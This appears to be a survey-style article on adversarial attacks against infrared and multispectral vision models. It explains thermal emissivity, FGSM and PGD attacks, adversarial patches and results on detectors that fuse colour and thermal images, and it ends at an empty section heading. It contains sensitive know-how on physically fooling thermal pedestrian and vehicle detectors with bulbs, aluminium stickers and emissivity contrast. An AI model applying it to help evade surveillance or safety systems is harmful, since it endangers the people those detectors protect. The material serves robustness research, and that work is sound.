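# Adversarial robustness of infrared and multispectral vision models

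## How infrared cameras see and how attacks on vision models work

Infrared and multispectral vision models are neural networks that classify images, or find objects in them, using light the eye cannot see. Some use infrared alone, and others combine it with ordinary red, green and blue (RGB) light. Their adversarial robustness is how well they keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters the input to make them fail. Most research on such attacks concerns ordinary colour photographs, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a network assign a wrong label with high confidence.

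Infrared imaging matters to adversarial robustness mainly because it changes what a physical attack requires. In software, an attacker can change the pixel values of an infrared image in the same way as those of any other image. To attack through a real infrared camera, the attacker needs a material or heat source that makes the camera record those values, and ink on paper often cannot.

### Reflected and emitted infrared

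Infrared runs from the red end of visible light to the edge of the microwaves, and it behaves very differently at the two ends. Near infrared (NIR), at roughly 0.7 to 1 micrometre, behaves much like a fourth colour. Cameras record the NIR that objects reflect from the sun or a lamp. Plants look very bright in NIR, and it passes through haze better than visible light does.

Thermal infrared is the longer-wavelength infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm. The wavelength at which a body emits most strongly, in micrometres, is about 2,900 divided by its temperature in kelvin. A surface at 300 K (27 °C) therefore peaks near 9.7 micrometres, while the sun, at about 5,800 K, peaks near 0.5 micrometres, in the middle of the visible range. A camera can use only the wavelengths that air transmits. *Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement and Non-Destructive Testing* (Usamentiaga,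 Venegas and colleagues, 2014) notes that almost no radiation between 5 and 7.5 micrometres gets through the atmosphere. Cameras therefore use a mid-wave band, about 3 to 5 micrometres, which suits hot objects, and a long-wave band, about 8 to 14 micrometres, which suits objects near room temperature. The exact limits of these bands vary by discipline.

Many earth-observation satellites record near infrared as well as visible light. The WorldView-3 satellite has a near-infrared channel covering 0.86 to 1.04 micrometres. Cars and surveillance systems that must find people in the dark often use long-wave thermal cameras, which need no lighting. Many cheaper "night vision" security cameras work in the near infrared and have their own infrared lamps. "Multispectral" can therefore describe either a single satellite sensor whose bands all record reflected light, or a colour camera and a thermal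 camera side by side. With the paired cameras, a disguise has to work through the light it reflects for the colour camera and the radiation it emits for the thermal camera.

### What a thermal camera receives

A perfect emitter, or blackbody, radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Real surfaces radiate less, and emissivity, written ε, is the fraction they manage, from 0 to 1. An opaque surface reflects whatever it does not absorb, and Kirchhoff's law makes its absorption equal to its emissivity, so it reflects the fraction 1 − ε. The grey-body approximation adds the two parts together and treats ε as the same at every wavelength:

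received radiation ∝ ε·T⁴ + (1 − ε)·T_surroundings⁴

Here T is the temperature of the surface and T_surroundings is the temperature of whatever it reflects, both in kelvin. Usamentiaga and colleagues add a term for radiation from the air, which has little effect on most measurements.

If a surface at 300 K has surroundings at 280 K and an emissivity of 0.95, typical of many paints, the sum of its emitted and reflected radiation is proportional to 0.95 × 300⁴ + 0.05 × 280⁴. A blackbody would radiate as much at about 299 K. With an emissivity of 0.1, typical of shiny aluminium, the equivalent blackbody temperature is about 282 K. The aluminium therefore looks about 17 degrees colder than the paint at the same actual temperature, and about 87% of the radiation the camera receives from it is reflected.

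Thermographers rely on this effect when they calibrate. They stick electrical tape of known emissivity to a metal part and read the temperature off the tape, which looks hotter in the thermal image than the bare metal around it. They also use crumpled aluminium foil as a mirror to measure the surroundings.

The contrast an attacker can get from differences in emissivity depends on the temperature of the surroundings that the surface reflects. If the surroundings are also at 300 K, the two terms add up to 300⁴ whatever ε is, and a pattern made only by varying emissivity disappears. If the surroundings are hotter than the surface, the metal looks warmer than the paint.

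Published models differ on how much reflection matters in everyday scenes. *Absorption-Based, Passive Range Imaging from Hyperspectral Thermal Measurements* (2023) leaves it out, assuming that emission dominates in the long-wave band. This assumption holds best for materials such as vegetation. Narayanan, Ramanagopal and Narasimhan (2025), in *Dual Band Thermal Videography*, hold that most scenes of interest to computer vision are close to ambient temperature, where the reflected and emitted parts are comparable in size. Much of the disagreement is about materials. Omitting the reflected term causes little error for leaves and skin, but it would remove most of the signal for glass, polished metal or an aluminium sticker.

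The fourth-power law also sums over all wavelengths, which no camera does. A real camera integrates over its own band:

signal = ∫ R(λ) · [ε(λ)·B(λ, T) + (1 − ε(λ))·B(λ, T_surroundings)] dλ

R(λ) is the camera's sensitivity at wavelength λ, and B is Planck's formula for blackbody radiation. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the result is nearly linear in T near room temperature. A linear mix of 300 K and 280 K again gives 299 and 282, so the fourth-power shortcut is harmless in this example. The assumption of constant emissivity is less reliable, because the emissivity of some materials varies even within the long-wave band. A material that stands out to one thermal camera may stand out less to another with a different filter.

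Finally, the camera converts the signal into an image. A typical thermal sensor records 14 bits, or 16,384 levels, and can separate temperatures 0.02 to 0.05 K apart. The image that reaches a vision model often has only 256 grey levels. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) treats this conversion as a single, roughly monotonic function, in which more radiation produces a brighter pixel. But the camera's gain control can change the scale from scene to scene, so a given grey value does not correspond to a fixed temperature.

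### The models and their scores

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, and an attacker tries to make that label wrong. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Here the attacker tries to remove a box or add a false one. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so the attacker tries to make it mislabel a region. An untargeted attack aims for any error, while a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer.

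Models that use several bands must merge them at some stage. In *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023) built classifiers for satellite images of aircraft at the two extremes, early and late fusion. The early-fusion classifier stacks red, green, blue and near infrared into a four-channel image and feeds it to one network. The late-fusion classifier sends the colour channels through one network and the near infrared through another, then joins the 512 features from each just before the final decision.

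Every classifier in the comparison, including those that used colour alone or near infrared alone, scored between 91.8% and 92.5%. The two fusion designs used the bands differently despite their similar scores, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to which band an attacker should target. Godfrey and colleagues swapped each image's near-infrared channel for that of another randomly chosen image and measured how much accuracy fell, then did the same with the colour channels. The early-fusion classifiers depended more on colour and the late-fusion classifiers more on near infrared. This may be because colour fills three of the four input channels in early fusion but only half of the joined features in late fusion. That explanation does not fit their segmentation models, where late fusion depended even less on near infrared than early fusion did, but they trained only one segmentation model of each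 kind, so this could be chance.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the attack's design. An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its derivatives, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A common black-box method is to build the attack on a model the attacker does have, because such attacks often transfer to the target.

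Average precision is the usual score for detectors. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall but lowers precision, and average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, commonly with an intersection-over-union of at least 0.5, meaning that the shared area is at least half of the combined area. Mean average precision (mAP) averages the result over the object classes. Some attack studies instead use the detector's own output on clean images as ground truth, so their figures measure how much the attack changes that output rather than accuracy against human labels.

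Attack success rate (ASR) is an even looser measure, since each study defines it for itself. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of cars that the detector misses at a confidence threshold of 0.6, so even a car without stickers can count as a success. In the paper's computer renderings, cars without stickers had an ASR of 2.1% against the detector Faster R-CNN and 25.15% against YOLOv3. An ASR is hard to interpret without the matching figure for an unaltered object, and preferably also for a random pattern of the same size.

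### Gradient attacks

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. A gradient attack holds the parameters still and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

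The original image is x, its correct label is y, and the model's parameters are θ. L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each input value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each response, +1 or −1. Here ε is the perturbation budget (not emissivity), the largest change the attack may make to any one value, often 8/255 of the full range. FGSM changes every value by ε in the direction that should increase the loss.

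Goodfellow and colleagues explain the damage as the sum of many small changes. Suppose one unit in a model multiplies n input values by weights whose average size is m. Shifting each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the unit's output by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so if each shifts by 8/255 and the average weight size is 0.001, the output changes by about 4.7. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

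In their experiments with handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on FGSM images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

FGSM takes a single step on the assumption that the loss is roughly a straight line nearby. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

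x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The superscript t counts the steps, and α is the size of each one. Π is the projection, which pulls the image back into the allowed set S whenever a step leaves it. With a budget of ε per value, the projection clips each value to within ε of its original. Attackers usually start from a random point in S and may restart several times. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points for each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would seldom do much better, though they acknowledged that rare points with much higher loss could exist.

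The same paper gives adversarial training its usual form, which is two nested optimisations. The inner one searches S for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer one adjusts the parameters to reduce that worst-case loss. The paper's best models kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, under the strongest attacks tested. Any protection this training gives applies to changes in S. Blurs, rotations and stickers usually lie outside S, so a model's resistance to them needs separate testing.

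A budget of 8/255 also doesn't correspond to a fixed temperature change. Eight grey levels represent a little under 1 K if the 256 levels of a thermal image span 30 K, and about 3 K if they span 100 K. Two studies with the same ε may therefore allow quite different physical changes.

### Patches, and why print can fail

A person standing in front of a camera cannot adjust every pixel by a hair. An adversarial patch gives up subtlety for concentration, since it is confined to a small region but may change that region as much as the medium allows. The attack replaces pixels where a gradient attack adds to them:

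x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p

M is a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p is the patch's content. The method dates from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), which describes a printed sticker that made a classifier label a scene a toaster with 99% confidence when the sticker was placed on a table. One sticker worked in many scenes, so the attacker did not need to know what else would be in view. A classifier gives one answer per image, and *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) points out that the sticker can succeed partly by looking more like a toaster than anything else in the picture does. A detector reports objects separately, so it can report a toaster and still report the person beside it.

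Patterns computed for one exact image tend to stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the variation into the optimisation, a method they named expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y_target | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

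Each t is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen set T, such as a rotation, a change of scale, a shift in brightness or added noise. E is the average over those draws. P(y_target | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's target label for the transformed input. The second term penalises visible difference, where d is the distance between the transformed altered input and the transformed original, and λ sets its weight. At every step the program draws new transformations, averages the gradients over them and updates x′. An attacker who does not mind a conspicuous patch can drop the penalty. To hide a person from a detector, the attacker replaces the first term with the detector's confidence that an object is present and minimises that confidence.

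Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier identified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59%. Making the attack work across a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the object. The attack also averages only over the transformations the attacker includes in T. A collection written for colour cameras includes rotations and lighting changes but not a surface warming in the sun.

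A more basic difficulty is that printed patterns usually disappear in thermal images. Coloured inks differ in how they reflect visible light, but in the long-wave band ordinary inks and paper tend to have similar, high emissivities, and being on the same sheet, they are at nearly the same temperature. The grey-body formula then gives nearly the same radiation for every part of the pattern, so the camera records a blank sheet. However, sunlight can warm dark areas more than pale ones, which may bring back a faint, blurred version of the pattern, and metallic inks can have low emissivity. Near-infrared cameras record reflected light, so whether the pattern appears depends on the dye. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, concluded that nobody can obtain an adversarial thermal image by printing one. The attacker has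 to change either the surface's temperature, as they did with bulbs, or its emissivity, as the aluminium car stickers do.

### Digital and physical evidence

Studies in this field test one of three things, and their results are not directly comparable. In an image-wide digital attack, the researcher computes a small change to every pixel of a stored image and feeds the result to the model. This measures how sensitive the model is to changes within a set limit. To use this attack in practice, someone would have to tamper with the data between the sensor and the model. The test does not show what the same person could do with physical materials such as tape.

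In a digital patch test, software pastes a pattern into recorded images. The change is local and large, as it would be with a real object, and researchers can repeat the test on thousands of images while holding everything else constant. But software can place any grey value next to any other, which may be impossible to reproduce physically. Zhu and colleagues first optimised a thermal patch pixel by pixel. It worked well on stored images, but they abandoned it because they could not make such fine-grained noise out of warm objects. A pasted patch also doesn't pass through the camera's lens, sensor or gain control.

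A physical trial puts a manufactured object in front of a real camera. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists what can go wrong between computing an attack and capturing it on camera, including device noise, shadow, occlusion, rotation and deformation. A trial includes whichever of these occur while it runs. Physical trials provide the most direct evidence that an attack works outside a computer, but usually the smallest amount, covering one or two objects, a few people and one camera model. Results can differ greatly between settings, as in the bulb study, where the pattern cut average precision by 64% when pasted into stored images and by 34% in recorded video of the real board.

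## Gradient attacks on infrared-only and RGB-only models

An attacker who can alter stored images and compute a model's gradients can fool infrared models about as thoroughly as RGB models. PGD with a budget of 8/255 removes most of the accuracy of ordinary infrared detectors. It is still unclear whether infrared models are slightly easier or harder to fool, because most comparisons change more than the band, such as the number of channels, the image contrast, the training data or the attack.

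### Infrared detectors under PGD

The most extensive results come from *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, which covers four widely used detectors and three infrared datasets for driving and pedestrian detection. Each PGD attack ran for 10 steps with a budget of 8/255. A detector's loss has one part for an object's class and another for the position of its box. The attacks targeted each part separately and then alternated between them. Alternating did the most damage in all twelve combinations of detector and dataset. The table gives mAP, out of 100, before and after the alternating attack for detectors that received standard training on unaltered images.

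| Detector | M3FD | FLIR-ADAS | KAIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 71.3 → 8.9 | 61.9 → 7.9 | 62.2 → 8.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.3 → 13.8 | 64.2 → 10.2 | 66.2 → 10.5 |
| YOLO-v8 | 81.6 → 11.8 | 68.7 → 7.9 | 74.9 → 7.2 |
| DINO | 86.9 → 15.3 | 76.7 → 11.5 | 80.8 → 11.8 |

The four detectors kept between 10% and 18% of their original scores. Their designs differ a lot (DINO is a transformer and the other three are not), so the weakness isn't specific to one architecture. Two models built specifically for infrared did no better on M3FD, where EFLNet fell from 88.1 to 6.4 and InfMAE from 84.7 to 12.7.

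Random noise was much less harmful than the alternating attack. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 6, presumably in grey levels out of 255, lowered YOLO-v8's score on M3FD from 81.6 to 51.7. The alternating attack, which can change each value by at most 8 levels, lowered it to 11.8.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks and Defences in Infrared Deep Learning Monitoring Systems*, Spasiano, Gennaro and Scardapane (2022) found that PGD weakens classifiers trained only on infrared images to recognise whether a person is present. They also attacked an infrared person detector in two ways, one of which exploits the base architecture that the detector shares with the classifier.

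The 2026 study attacked only detectors trained on the infrared images in M3FD and KAIST, although both datasets also contain colour images. These results therefore don't show how infrared compares with colour.

### Grey photographs in place of infrared

An early attempt at a direct comparison, *Study of Adversarial Machine Learning with Infrared Examples for Surveillance Applications* (2020), used simulated infrared. The researchers converted CIFAR-10's small colour photographs to greyscale, adjusted the contrast, applied a Gaussian filter and kept a single channel. They trained a small eight-layer network and a much deeper ResNet on both the colour and the simulated infrared images, giving four models, and attacked each with PGD.

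The small network's accuracy fell from 55% to 10% on colour images and from 49% to 11% on simulated infrared. The ResNet's accuracy fell from about 92% to 14.6% on colour and from 75.8% to 12.2% on simulated infrared. The ResNet kept about 16% of its original accuracy on both image types, but all four models ended close to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes. A difference in robustness could easily have existed at a smaller attack budget and disappeared at this one. The paper describes the budget as a tunable parameter but doesn't give its value.

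A greyed and filtered photograph also isn't infrared data. It still records reflected visible light, so shadows and printed patterns keep their contrast even where a thermal camera would record almost none. It contains no information about temperature or emissivity, so a warm engine looks the same as a cold one. It also imitates near infrared poorly, because green leaves stay dark in it when they should be bright. The experiment therefore tests the loss of colour and fine detail. The researchers also ran their models on real long-wave infrared images of ships, but for those images the text reports only the improvements from adversarial training.

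### One detector design, two cameras

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) made a closer comparison by changing the camera while keeping the detector design and attack the same. Their videos show nine military and civilian vehicles driving in circles a kilometre or more away. The visible-light camera filmed by day, and the mid-wave infrared camera by day and night. They trained a separate YOLOv3 detector for each of these three conditions.

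They then computed a universal perturbation for each detector, a single faint pattern that the attacker adds to every frame. This attack is weaker than ordinary PGD, which computes a new change for each image, but it needs no further computation once the attacker has the pattern. They optimised the pattern using the PGD update with a budget of 8/255, aiming to make the detector report nothing. They used only two of the vehicles for the optimisation and tested the pattern on the other seven.

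Mean mAP (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.62 to 0.02 for mid-wave infrared by day, from 0.63 to 0.08 for mid-wave infrared by night, and from 0.70 to 0.19 for visible light. The infrared detectors therefore did worse under attack, whereas one would expect them to do better if infrared itself gave any protection.

The evidence for a difference between the cameras is weaker than the evidence that the pattern sharply reduces detection performance on both. The visible-light video was greyscale, so the results don't compare infrared with RGB. The infrared videos had hand-drawn bounding boxes, but the researchers calculated the visible-light boxes from each vehicle's distance, angle and dimensions, which may have affected training. They also trained only one detector and one pattern per condition. In visible light, the effect varied widely between vehicles, with the pattern reducing mAP by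 55% for one armoured personnel carrier and by 96% for a pickup truck. In daytime infrared, it reduced mAP by at least 93% for every vehicle.

A control experiment confirmed that the pattern mattered. The researchers computed a pattern from infrared video at 1,500 metres and applied it at the other distances, which lowered mean mAP from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise with the same perturbation budget left mean mAP at 0.55, and the same pattern with its values shuffled lowered it only to 0.46.

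This also limits what anyone can infer from experiments with random corruption. *AVID* (2026), a dataset of paired RGB and infrared images of tiny aerial targets, includes a benchmark that applies the same simulated noise and blur to both. The benchmark fits distributions to two classes of image data and computes the Bhattacharyya bound, an upper limit on the error of an ideal classifier that knows those distributions. At the highest severity, the bound rose by an average of 0.132 for RGB and 0.052 for infrared across seven kinds of corruption. The infrared classes stayed better separated, but much of the difference came from noise. Under speckle noise, the bound rose from 0.148 to 0.375 for RGB and from 0.162 to 0.222 for infrared. Under Gaussian blur, the two rose by almost the same amount. *AVID* warns against reading the averages as a universal ranking of sensors, and they are even weaker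 evidence about robustness to attacks.

### Thermal images in a shared embedding

The best evidence that infrared can be harder to attack comes from a different kind of model. ImageBind converts colour images, thermal images, sounds and text into vectors in one shared space, called an embedding, where related items should lie close together. It can classify an image without further training by finding the label whose text vector is nearest. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked it by moving an image's vector towards the text of a label they had chosen. They used PGD to minimise

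1 − cos( f(x + δ), g(y_target) )

where f and g are the image and text encoders, δ is the change to the image, and the cosine, which they call alignment, is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. They ran 7,500 steps at each budget. The colour images were 100 ImageNet photographs with targets drawn at random from the other images' labels. The thermal images were 100 crops of street scenes, each labelled "person" or "street", and the target was the wrong one of the two.

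| Budget (out of 255) | RGB success | RGB alignment | Thermal success | Thermal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0% | 0.089 | 32% | 0.053 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.574 | 39% | 0.068 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.868 | 87% | 0.165 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.924 | 100% | 0.284 |
| 16 | 100% | 0.955 | 100% | 0.421 |
| 32 | 100% | 0.969 | 100% | 0.558 |

ImageBind mislabels 32% of the thermal crops without any attack, and because there are only two labels, every mistake counts as a success for the attacker. Among the correctly labelled crops, a budget of 1/255 changed the label of roughly one in ten. The same budget succeeded on 93% of the colour images, although the attacker there had to produce one specific label out of many. For this encoder, thermal images were harder to attack at very small budgets, but the advantage in classification had gone by 8/255.

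Thermal images are less well protected than the alignment figures suggest. Before any attack, their average alignment with the correct label is only 0.076, against 0.288 for colour images. At 8/255, an attacked thermal image is nearly four times as well aligned with the wrong label as an unattacked one is with the correct label. The classifier picks the label with the highest alignment, so even a low alignment with the wrong label causes an error if alignment with the correct label is lower.

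Zhang and colleagues offer two conjectures about the weaker alignment. The first is that thermal images start out less aligned with the target, which they take as a sign of lower susceptibility. However, the starting difference is only 0.036, compared with 0.64 at 8/255, and an image's starting alignment is weak evidence of how fast its vector moves when the pixels change. The second is that the attacker has fewer values to change, because a thermal image has one channel and a colour image has three.

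### Testing the channel-count explanation

The number of channels affects the total change the budget allows. One measure of this total is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attack changes each of n values by the full ε, the L2 norm of the change is ε√n.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and a single-channel image of the same size has 50,176. With ε = 8/255, the largest possible L2 change is about 12.2 for the colour image and 7.0 for the single-channel one. The ratio is √3 (about 1.73) at any image size and any ε.

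This is much too small to explain the thermal results. At 32/255, the thermal attack reached an alignment of 0.558, slightly below what the colour attack reached at 1/255, even though its L2 budget was about 18 times as large (32 divided by √3). If the effect grew in proportion to the number of values, a factor of three would still not close that gap. Most of the gap must have another cause, and the encoder's training is a likely one. ImageBind was trained to match thermal images to colour images, so it connects thermal images to text only indirectly.

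Nor does a smaller total change always mean a weaker attack. Consider a model that multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, and call the weights on one pixel's three colour values w_R, w_G and w_B. If the attacker can change each colour separately, the largest shift in the output is

ε · Σ ( |w_R| + |w_G| + |w_B| )

summed over all the pixels. If the image is grey and the model receives three identical copies, with the same change in each copy, the largest shift is

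ε · Σ | w_R + w_G + w_B |

When a pixel's three weights are all 0.001, both formulas give 0.003ε, so the extra channels don't help the attacker. When the weights are 0.002, −0.001 and −0.001, as in a filter that responds to redness, the formulas give 0.004ε for the colour attacker and zero for the grey attacker. Extra channels therefore help an attacker to the extent that the model relies on differences between colours. A model trained from scratch on one channel may also learn larger weights to make up for the missing inputs, which would let an attacker achieve the same effect by changing fewer values.

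The vehicle study is a partial check, because van Lier and colleagues copied every greyscale frame into three channels and computed a three-channel pattern for each camera. The attacker could therefore change the same number of values in visible light and in infrared, and infrared still did worse. Because the three copies could differ, the attacker had more freedom than with a real single-channel video stream, but this was true for both cameras.

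### Attacks carried over from another band

Attackers may have a model trained on one band when their target uses another. Kalin, Noever and colleagues (*Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, 2021) tested this situation with VEDAI, a set of aerial images of vehicles. They trained six copies of a small classifier, MobileNetV2, each on a different version of the images. Test accuracy was 73.6% for infrared, 76.4% for full colour, and between 77.0% and 79.8% for red, green, blue and grey. They then computed attacks on one version and tried them on the models trained on the others.

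The six attacks, all from the Foolbox software library, were FGSM; FGM, which follows the gradient itself rather than only its sign; three forms of PGD; and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The infrared model resisted FGSM and FGM computed on any other channel, and Kalin and colleagues recommend an infrared classifier as protection against those two. Choosing a different channel did not stop the other four attacks. The paper's wording is unclear here, but it seems to mean that those four reduced accuracy to zero on most channels.

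The paper gives no perturbation budget, so both halves of the result are hard to interpret. An attack that fails at 1/255 might succeed at 4/255, and a large enough change would fool any model. DeepFool has no fixed budget, so its success rate means little without the size of the changes it made. Kalin and colleagues also motivate their defence with a vehicle's heat signature, but these images do not contain one because the infrared band in VEDAI is near infrared.

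Other transfer results conflict. Bisogni, Cascone and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attacks through architectures and spectra in face recognition*, computed FGSM perturbations on a face-recognition network trained on visible, near-infrared or thermal images, then added the noise to images from another band to attack a different network. They report that this fooled the most popular architectures and in the worst cases made the network useless for recognising faces. In the vehicle videos, by contrast, a pattern computed for infrared by day reduced the visible-light detector's mAP by only 29%, and the visible-light pattern reduced infrared mAP by 7% by day and 2% by night. Patterns lost more than half of their effect even between day and night with the same infrared camera. These patterns had to work on every frame and the researchers did not design them to transfer, so an attacker who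 optimised for several bands at once might do better.

A failed transfer attack shows only that the two models' gradients point in different enough directions. An attacker who obtains the infrared model can compute that model's gradients directly, and the PGD results on infrared detectors measure this kind of attack.

One-step attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, because the loss may not be roughly linear, as FGSM assumes. For example, an attacker might be allowed to change one value by up to 8 levels in either direction, starting from a loss of 1. As the value increases, the loss rises to 1.1 after one level and then falls to 0.5 at eight. As the value decreases, the loss dips to 0.9 after one level and then climbs to 3 at eight. The gradient at the starting point is positive, so FGSM raises the value by eight levels, which lowers the loss. The model looks robust, even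 though lowering the value by eight levels would fool it. PGD from the original point stops near the small peak one level up, but PGD from a random starting point four levels down reaches the loss of 3. This is why careful evaluations use many steps and several random starts.

Some models also have gradients that are close to zero or misleading near ordinary images, which is called gradient masking. FGSM then has no useful direction to follow, but harmful changes to the image still exist, and an attacker may find them by building the attack on another model with smoother gradients. Kalin and colleagues found that one-step attacks failed on infrared while iterative attacks were much more successful, which is better explained by the weakness of one-step attacks than by the robustness of the infrared band.

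### Contrast, training data and attack strength

Contrast may explain part of the gap that Van Lier and colleagues found between the cameras, although they do not report the contrast of either camera's images. A fixed perturbation budget can remove a larger share of the contrast from a low-contrast image than from a high-contrast one. If a vehicle differs from its background by 20 grey levels, an attacker with a budget of 8 levels per pixel can darken one and brighten the other until only 4 levels remain. If they differ by 100, then 84 remain. Gradient attacks usually make subtler changes than erasing an object's outline, but the same proportion applies to any feature the model uses. Low-contrast infrared images should therefore be easier to attack, unless the researcher stretches their contrast before adding the perturbation.

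The detectors' pretraining data may also have affected the results. All three started from weights learned on a large collection of ordinary colour photographs, which greyscale visible video resembles more closely than mid-wave infrared does. The visible-light detector also had the highest score before the attack. One detector per camera is too few to tell how much of its remaining 0.19 comes from the band and how much from these initial advantages.

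An attack budget of 8/255 is often too large to distinguish two models, because both score near zero. Van Lier and colleagues tested a range of budgets on daytime infrared images, where the detector scored 0.59 without an attack. The score fell to 0.39 at 4/255, 0.18 at 5/255, 0.16 at 6/255 and 0.04 at 7/255. Differences between bands would be easiest to see between 4/255 and 6/255, but the researchers did not repeat the series for visible light. Results also depend on the type of attack. Pomponi (2023) reports two new attacks that outperformed established ones on both RGB and infrared models, so a model that withstands an older attack may still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

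Paired datasets such as M3FD would allow a much cleaner test. Researchers could train several copies of the same detector on each image type (colour, grey versions of the colour images, and infrared), then attack every copy across a range of budgets. The difference in robustness between the colour and grey models would show the effect of removing colour, including the smaller number of channels. If contrast were matched, the difference between the grey and infrared models would show the effect of the spectral band.

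## Gradient attacks on models that combine several bands

The published experiments on combined colour and thermal images consistently show that an extra band can protect a model against a weak attack on one of its other bands. They also show that the protection shrinks as the attack gets stronger, and that an attacker who can change every band removes most of what is left. They don't settle whether a combined model is more robust than a single-band one, because they rarely attack a comparable single-band model.

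### Attacks on one band and on all of them

The argument for an extra band is simplest for a model that adds up the evidence from each band. Suppose colour contributes 3 points towards the correct label, infrared contributes another 3, and the model is right whenever the total is above zero. An attack that lowers the colour evidence by 5 points defeats a colour-only model, whose total falls to −2, but the combined model stays correct with a total of 1. If the attacker can also lower the infrared evidence by 5 points, the combined total falls to −4 and the model fails. An attacker who can lower the colour evidence by 7 points can defeat the combined model through colour alone.

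Whether an attacker can reach both bands depends on the system. A colour camera and a thermal camera may send their images over separate links, so an attacker who tampers with one may have no access to the other. The bands of a satellite image usually arrive together, so an attack on only one is less realistic.

Extra bands also give the attacker more values to change, which matters most when a model relies on differences between bands. For example, a model might pick out plants by subtracting red from near infrared. An attacker who controls one of those bands can shift the difference by ε, and one who controls both can shift it by 2ε.

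Some neural networks combine bands in ways that help the attacker, instead of adding the evidence from each band. For example, some fusion designs compare a feature from each band and keep the larger value, so an attack that inflates the feature in one band overrides the clean value from the other.

### Attacks on colour and thermal segmentation

*Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compared attacks on one band with attacks on both. The target was MFNet, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene using a colour image and a thermal image. The dataset has 1,569 image pairs, about half taken at night, and nine classes including background. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted and true pixels overlap for each class, averaged over the classes. The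 paper's ratios imply a score of about 0.377 without an attack.

| Attack | Budget (out of 255) | Colour attacked | Thermal attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10 | 0.158 | 0.206 | 0.127 |
| FGSM | 20 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.113 |
| FGSM | 40 | 0.132 | 0.129 | 0.106 |
| PGD | 10 | 0.199 | 0.208 | 0.132 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.139 | 0.153 | 0.104 |
| PGD | 40 | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.103 |

At a budget of 10/255, PGD on the colour image alone removed 47% of the model's score, while PGD on both the colour and thermal images removed 65%. Leaving the thermal image clean therefore preserved some performance at this budget, but it made almost no difference at 40/255.

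The scores converge partly because they have reached a floor. Yu and colleagues also report the share of each class's pixels the model labels correctly, averaged over the nine classes. Under the strongest PGD attack on both images, this average was 0.111, or one ninth, the score a model would get by labelling every pixel as background.

The results at 10/255 probably understate the damage. FGSM did more harm than PGD in all three columns at that setting, but PGD with enough well-chosen steps should do at least as much harm as a single step. The paper doesn't give the number or size of the PGD steps, so PGD may have stopped too early.

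Yu and colleagues conclude that the combined model was as vulnerable as a single-band one, but they report no scores for a single-band model. *Adversarial Robustness in RGB-Skeleton Action Recognition* (2024) makes that comparison for models that recognise actions from video and the positions of a person's joints. When an attacker changed one input, the combined model always did worse than a model that used only the other, clean input. If colour and thermal models behave the same way, an operator who knew that one camera was under attack would do better to switch to a model that uses only the other camera.

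### Merging the images before analysing them

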